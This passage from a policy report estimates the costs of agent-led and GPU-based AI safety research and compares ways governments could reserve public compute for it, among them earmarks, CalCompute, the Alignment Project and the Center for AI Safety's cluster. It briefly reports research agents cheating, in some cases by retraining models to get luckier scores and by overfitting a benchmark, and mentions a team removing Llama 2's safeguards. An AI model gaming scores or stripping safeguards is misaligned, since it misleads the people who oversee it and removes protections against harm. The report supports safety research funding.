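The agents cost more than the chips. Each agent used about $4 of Claude an hour through Anthropic's interface, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. Training 150 models in that time takes 75 GPU-hours, worth about $300. If a human needed one working day per method, the 150 attempts would cost $180,000 in pay. Replacing the human with agents would raise the chips' share of the total cost from 0.2% to 24%.

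With larger experiments, chips account for nearly all of the cost. If each of the 150 attempts were a midtraining run of a 120-billion-parameter model, the search would take 103,500 GPU-hours, worth $413,000, while the agents might still cost only a few thousand dollars. Chen and colleagues expect harder alignment failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days, and finding those would take many long runs. So as agents improve, the main shortage in safety research could shift from people to chips, at least for problems where a program can score the result.

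An allocation of public GPU time doesn't include Anthropic's or OpenAI's strongest agents, however. The companies sell these through their own interfaces, so a team with free GPU-hours still has to pay for them or get credits. At $4 an hour, the $1 million in safety credits that OpenAI offered through NAIRR would pay for 250,000 hours of an agent's work. Credits on that scale could be worth more to a small safety group than a large block of GPU time.

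The alternative is to run an open-weight agent on the public machine. One copy of a trillion-parameter model takes 12 of Isambard-AI's chips. Over 48 hours it would use 576 GPU-hours, worth $2,300, more than twice what five Claude agents cost. But many agents can share one copy, and if 12 did, each would cost about as much as a Claude agent. A team with free GPU-hours and no cash would be happy to run only five agents. Including the training runs, a Gateway award would cover 15 such searches.

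Chen and colleagues used only Claude models as researchers, so it is not known whether an open-weight agent would find equally good methods. A university group could test this by substituting an open-weight model in the software that runs the agents, which Anthropic has released.

Agents can also waste compute. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent trained the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. This wastes little compute when runs take 30 minutes, but if each run took 690 GPU-hours, 26 repeats would use nearly 18,000 GPU-hours.

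### When an extra GPU-hour helps

Extra compute most helps a team that has the people and a well-designed experiment but can't afford the chips. For example, a university group that wants to compare four pretrained models may have a postdoc on the payroll and the code ready, but it is unlikely to find $319,000 for GPUs. Nearly every hour of compute it receives would go to research that wouldn't otherwise happen.

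A two-person nonprofit team that tests closed models would get almost nothing from the same 80,000 hours of compute, unless it could use open-weight models instead. The team needs more time with the closed models, a higher request limit and perhaps a third member.

Most interpretability and fine-tuning teams are somewhere in between. They could pay for their main experiment anyway, so the first few hundred free hours mostly save them money. They can use further hours to repeat the experiment with other random seeds or on a larger model. These runs make the existing result more reliable rather than adding a new one, but they are still useful because a method can work at one model size and fail at another.

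Extra GPU-hours are useful to teams that use agents as long as someone can tell a real improvement from a lucky one. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A thousand more GPU-hours would probably have raised the score on that benchmark without making the model any safer.

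## How could public compute be steered towards safety, and what are the objections?

Governments have five main ways to steer public computing time towards safety research. They can favour safety when reviewers score proposals in open calls, or reserve a share of a machine for safety work. They can also give a safety institute computing time to pass on to others, build a service for one kind of safety experiment, or award computing time together with research grants.

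| Design | Who picks the projects | How fast | Scale | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring criterion | Reviewers from many fields | Weeks to months | Depends on who applies and wins | NAIRR's first call, whose safety theme didn't last |
| Earmark | Safety specialists, if the programme appoints them | Same as any other call | 2.4 million GPU-hours a year at 5% of Isambard-AI | No general safety earmark in NAIRR, AIRR or the AI factories |
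| Institute's share | The institute's staff | Possibly days | Unpublished for AISI | The midtraining study by O'Brien and colleagues |
| Specialised service | The researchers, within the models on offer | No wait for an allocation | Whichever models the operators keep loaded | The National Deep Inference Fabric |
| Grants with compute | Expert reviewers and funders | About five months | Up to £5 million of cloud credits | The Alignment Project, with over 60 projects |

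A specialised service is the narrowest of these designs. The National Deep Inference Fabric suits interpretability because many researchers want to do similar things to the same few models. Governments could build a similar service for testing AI agents, which is awkward to do on a shared supercomputer. A few racks of ordinary servers, cut off from other users and able to run Docker containers, might be enough. But nobody could pretrain a model on them, so teams with large training runs would still need one of the other designs.

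### Scoring criteria and earmarks

UKRI could add AI safety to the priority areas of its next open call with one line of text. That could move a borderline safety project into a higher tier. But officials can remove the line just as easily, as NAIRR's organisers did with safe AI. Most reviewers would also still come from other fields.

With an earmark, safety proposals compete only with one another, and the programme can recruit reviewers who know the field. An earmark also helps researchers plan. A university that expects a fair chance of machine time every year has a better reason to hire an engineer who can manage large training runs.

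The usual argument for favouring safety work is that the market supplies too little of it. Schmidt Sciences calls basic safety science a global public good, because its benefits are spread widely and may take years to appear. Companies have a stronger incentive to spend on capabilities and products. Schmidt Sciences concludes that philanthropists should support academics and nonprofits, but the argument applies to governments too.

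This argument supports spending more on safety, but not specifically on GPU-hours. Most safety teams would probably benefit more from cash. The best argument for an earmark is that the government already owns Isambard-AI, so UKRI could reserve part of it for safety work without a new budget, although researchers in other fields would get less time on it.

### California's CalCompute

California nearly wrote something like an earmark into law. An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, an AI safety bill, would have created a public computing cluster called CalCompute, with a "primary focus" on equitable innovation and research into deploying large AI models safely and securely. A later version broadened this to AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

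A year later he signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also revived CalCompute, describing it with the same four adjectives and reserving no computing time for safety. A consortium of 14 people would design the cluster and recommend a process for choosing its users and projects. Universities and national laboratories get four seats, labour organisations three, public-interest groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates three, and technology experts four. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, mentions AI safety as one suitable background for the technology experts, but the bill doesn't require anyone to appoint a safety researcher.

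The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only when the Legislature funds it. In May 2026, the consortium's website still listed no members because the Legislature had not appropriated the money. In August, California's register of agency reports showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*.

California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million for a shared AI network, according to CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The University of California is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal. California's colleges mainly want cheaper and more private alternatives to ChatGPT. Safety researchers could still benefit, because a model on a university's own machine doesn't change in the middle of an experiment, as a company's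 might.

If CalCompute goes ahead, who gets to use it will matter more to safety researchers than the word "safe" in its founding law, because a drug-discovery project can also be safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to give alignment researchers money and compute. It began with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered up to £5 million of cloud credits on top of the grants, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In February 2026 OpenAI added £5.6 million, and support from Microsoft and others helped bring the total to over £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

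The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million that averaged about £450,000. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The UK round awarded about three times as much, or $36 million at the exchange rate Transformer used. An older British programme, ARIA's Safeguarded AI, is larger still, at £59 million.

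AISI received more than 800 applications for the grants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Applicants first sent a short outline, which AISI judged on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted team then worked with an AISI researcher on its plan and budget. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, these advisers had no part in the final assessment. Unlike NAIRR's reviewers, AISI's could explicitly credit a project for how much it would contribute to alignment.

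AISI announced the winners in February 2026, more than five months after the deadline of 10 September 2025. It had planned to sort through the outlines in a week and make final decisions by 19 November. Small cash grants can reach researchers much faster. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, usually decides within five working days whether to cover the cost of GPUs or model access for a student project, according to its *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*.

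The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) decides on funding and compute together. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), it promised "a substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers", but left the process for allocating Amazon's credits until later. Transformer names Anthropic as a second source of compute. Teams can also get credits for querying closed models, access that a supercomputer can't provide. They can ask for dedicated hardware if their work is too sensitive for a shared cloud and the request is proportionate to the project.

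AISI normally pays grants monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. This could be difficult for a small nonprofit with little cash. Credits help because the team doesn't have to pay a large cloud bill and wait to be reimbursed.

Amazon's credits are worth less than they may sound. The £5 million in credits, about $6.7 million, would buy roughly a million GPU-hours at Amazon's own prices. Isambard-AI could supply that in eight days. If sixty projects shared the credits equally, each would get about 17,000 GPU-hours, enough for 24 midtraining runs with a 120-billion-parameter model but not for one alignment pretraining run.

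The projects probably need different amounts of compute. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI control, which probably takes little compute. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, which could take a lot. A bundled grant can give each team a different mix of money and compute, while an open call for GPU-hours would be of little use to the economists.

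The Alignment Project's main weakness is that it may not last. In February AISI said the next round would open in the summer of 2026. By August it had closed applications and said a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to run other academic grants. A team that needs two years to build up its engineering can't rely on a fund that may run only once.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, have backed the same fund from the start. The fund provides grants and cloud credits, so Canada's support doesn't reserve time on its own public machines for safety. Researchers in any country may apply, so Canadians would have been eligible anyway. Canada gains more alignment research and perhaps some say over it, since AISI lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. For a country without a suitable supercomputer, joining such a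 fund may be the easiest way to help.

### A cluster that only does safety

The Center for AI Safety's free cluster is the closest existing thing to public compute reserved for safety work, although philanthropy pays for it. The cluster has 32 servers with eight chips each, hosted on Oracle's cloud, according to the center's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*.

Staff approve each project in advance, under the Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form*. Anyone who uses the cluster for an unapproved topic can permanently lose access. Once a project is approved, the lead researcher can add up to four collaborators, and nobody on the project has a limit on GPU-hours. Software allocates the GPUs as people submit jobs. To keep their access, teams must report on their progress three times a year, after the deadlines of the main machine-learning conferences.

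This seems to work well for small and medium-sized experiments. The Center for AI Safety names 16 professors among its users, from universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich, and lists about 50 papers. One team spent a few hundred dollars removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2, and the model then refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. Another built a lie detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie.

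The cluster is less suitable for pretraining. One alignment pretraining run would occupy all 256 chips for about six and a half days, but jobs normally stop after 48 hours, and large ones get lower priority.

The centre also now accepts new outside users on its cluster only if they have safety funding from Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences says its programme had awarded over $10 million to 27 projects by July 2025. Its reviewers therefore do much of the selection, and the teams that arrive already have money for staff. UKRI could copy this by giving Alignment Project winners quick access to Isambard-AI, much as EuroHPC JU does for projects with EU research grants.

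### What 5% of Isambard-AI would buy

Five per cent of Isambard-AI's maximum output for a year is about 2.4 million GPU-hours, roughly twice what the Center for AI Safety's cluster can supply. That is enough for 120 pretraining runs of 20,000 GPU-hours each, or 107 if the machine is available 90% of the time.

It would be odd to spend all of it on pretraining. Here is a more balanced way to divide it:

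| Use | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Eight comparisons of four pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters | 640,000 |
| One comparison of four models ten times larger, trained on the same amount of text | 800,000 |
| 70 awards of 10,000 hours for fine-tuning, interpretability and agent-led searches | 700,000 |
| Urgent tests of new open-weight models | 260,000 |

Renting the chips at the Lambda price would cost about $9.6 million (£7.2 million). Staff could cost more. The 79 projects in the first three rows other than urgent tests would each need staff, and even 30 grants of the Alignment Project's average size would total £13.5 million.

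By itself, a 5% earmark would also give safety a slightly smaller share of Isambard-AI than its 6.4 to 8.3% share of AI papers. AISI's time and any awards in the open calls would add to this, provided officials treated the 5% as a minimum. If they redirected every safety proposal to the earmarked time, the 5% would become a maximum.

### Objections to an earmark

Reserved chips could sit idle while other scientists queue for them. Demand for the Center for AI Safety's cluster suggests that safety researchers would use the time, but unevenly over the year. The centre warns that chips may be impossible to book before conference deadlines, and demand presumably falls afterwards. UKRI could therefore reserve a set number of hours each year instead of 272 particular chips. Any hours that safety teams hadn't claimed by the end of each quarter could go back to the general pool.

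A bigger risk is that officials will fill the reserve with ordinary work and call it safety. If projects in a broadly defined reserve split in the same proportion as the papers Silva reclassified, only about 650,000 of the 2.4 million hours would go to safety in the narrow sense. Having specialists approve projects in advance helps but doesn't settle every case. Even the Center for AI Safety lists papers on detecting Android malware and finding flaws in ordinary software, which many people would call cybersecurity. A programme can at least publish its definition and let others argue about the borderline cases.

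Some people worry that safety research will speed up the development of more powerful AI, and for some projects this is a real problem. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, for example, have a grant from the Alignment Project to study a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance, which any AI company would like. The Center for AI Safety excludes work that makes models safer by improving their general abilities. A public programme could adopt the same rule, but it would lose some good projects, because a model that follows instructions better is often both safer and more useful. Asking reviewers to weigh the safety benefits against the gains in general ability seems better than a ban.

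Taxpayers may also ask why AI companies don't pay for all of this, since the companies build the systems and own most of the chips. They do pay for some of it. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, an industry-backed fund gave over $5 million to 11 projects, including one by Apollo Research on monitoring AI agents for scheming. At the Lambda price, $5 million would buy 1.25 million GPU-hours, or about half of the 5% reserve.

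But companies can stop giving whenever they like, and they have an interest in which research gets done. In the Alignment Project, they may score applications by their own criteria. A compulsory levy spent by an independent body would be fairer. Until a government introduces one, a public machine is one of the few places where researchers can run large experiments without asking an AI company for help.

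Scientists in other fields object that open competition should already find the best projects, so an earmark can only let in worse ones. They would be right if reviewers could compare an alignment experiment with a fusion simulation, but few reviewers know both fields. Applicants also still compete under an earmark. The Alignment Project, for example, turned down about 12 of every 13.

Still, a reserve could be too large. To check, UKRI could have both the safety panel and the general panel score a sample of proposals. If even the safety panel scored the weakest safety projects that received compute time well below projects that the open call rejected, the reserve should shrink.

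When a safety institute holds a share of public compute, its allocation decisions can be hard to scrutinise. AISI can give outsiders time on Isambard-AI without a public call, so nobody outside AISI can tell whether it favours friends or passes over critics. It ran the Alignment Project with published criteria, a separate panel for the final decision and a public list of winners. It could allocate computing time to outsiders in the same way, while keeping its discretion for urgent or secret work. If UKRI then drew lots among proposals that AISI's reviewers rated about equally, the programme would combine expert judgement with a fair way to measure additionality.

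### What a programme would have to publish

To judge any of these designs, people outside the programme would need to know:

- how many GPU-hours each project received and how many it used, in a common unit such as H100-hours
- what each project was about, who ran it and how it got its time
- how the programme defines safety, with totals under both a narrow and a broad definition
- how many hours safety teams requested, and how this compares with other fields
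- how much time a safety institute used itself and how much it passed on
- what unsuccessful applicants did instead
- what came out of each project, including experiments that failed

Programmes already collect or publish some of this information. NAIRR posts a description of every award online, and EuroHPC JU requires final reports. The Center for AI Safety asks users to credit its cluster in their papers, so anyone can search for the results. Information on compute hours and what happened to unsuccessful applicants is harder to find, and it makes the most difference to the answer.

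Suppose UKRI reserves 2.4 million GPU-hours and the teams use 2 million. Independent reviewers decide that 1.5 million of these went to safety in the narrow sense. A follow-up of teams that lost the lottery finds that they did 40% of their planned work anyway on rented chips. The subsidy produced about 900,000 GPU-hours of safety research that wouldn't otherwise have happened. That is enough for 45 pretraining runs, compared with 120 for the full amount reserved.
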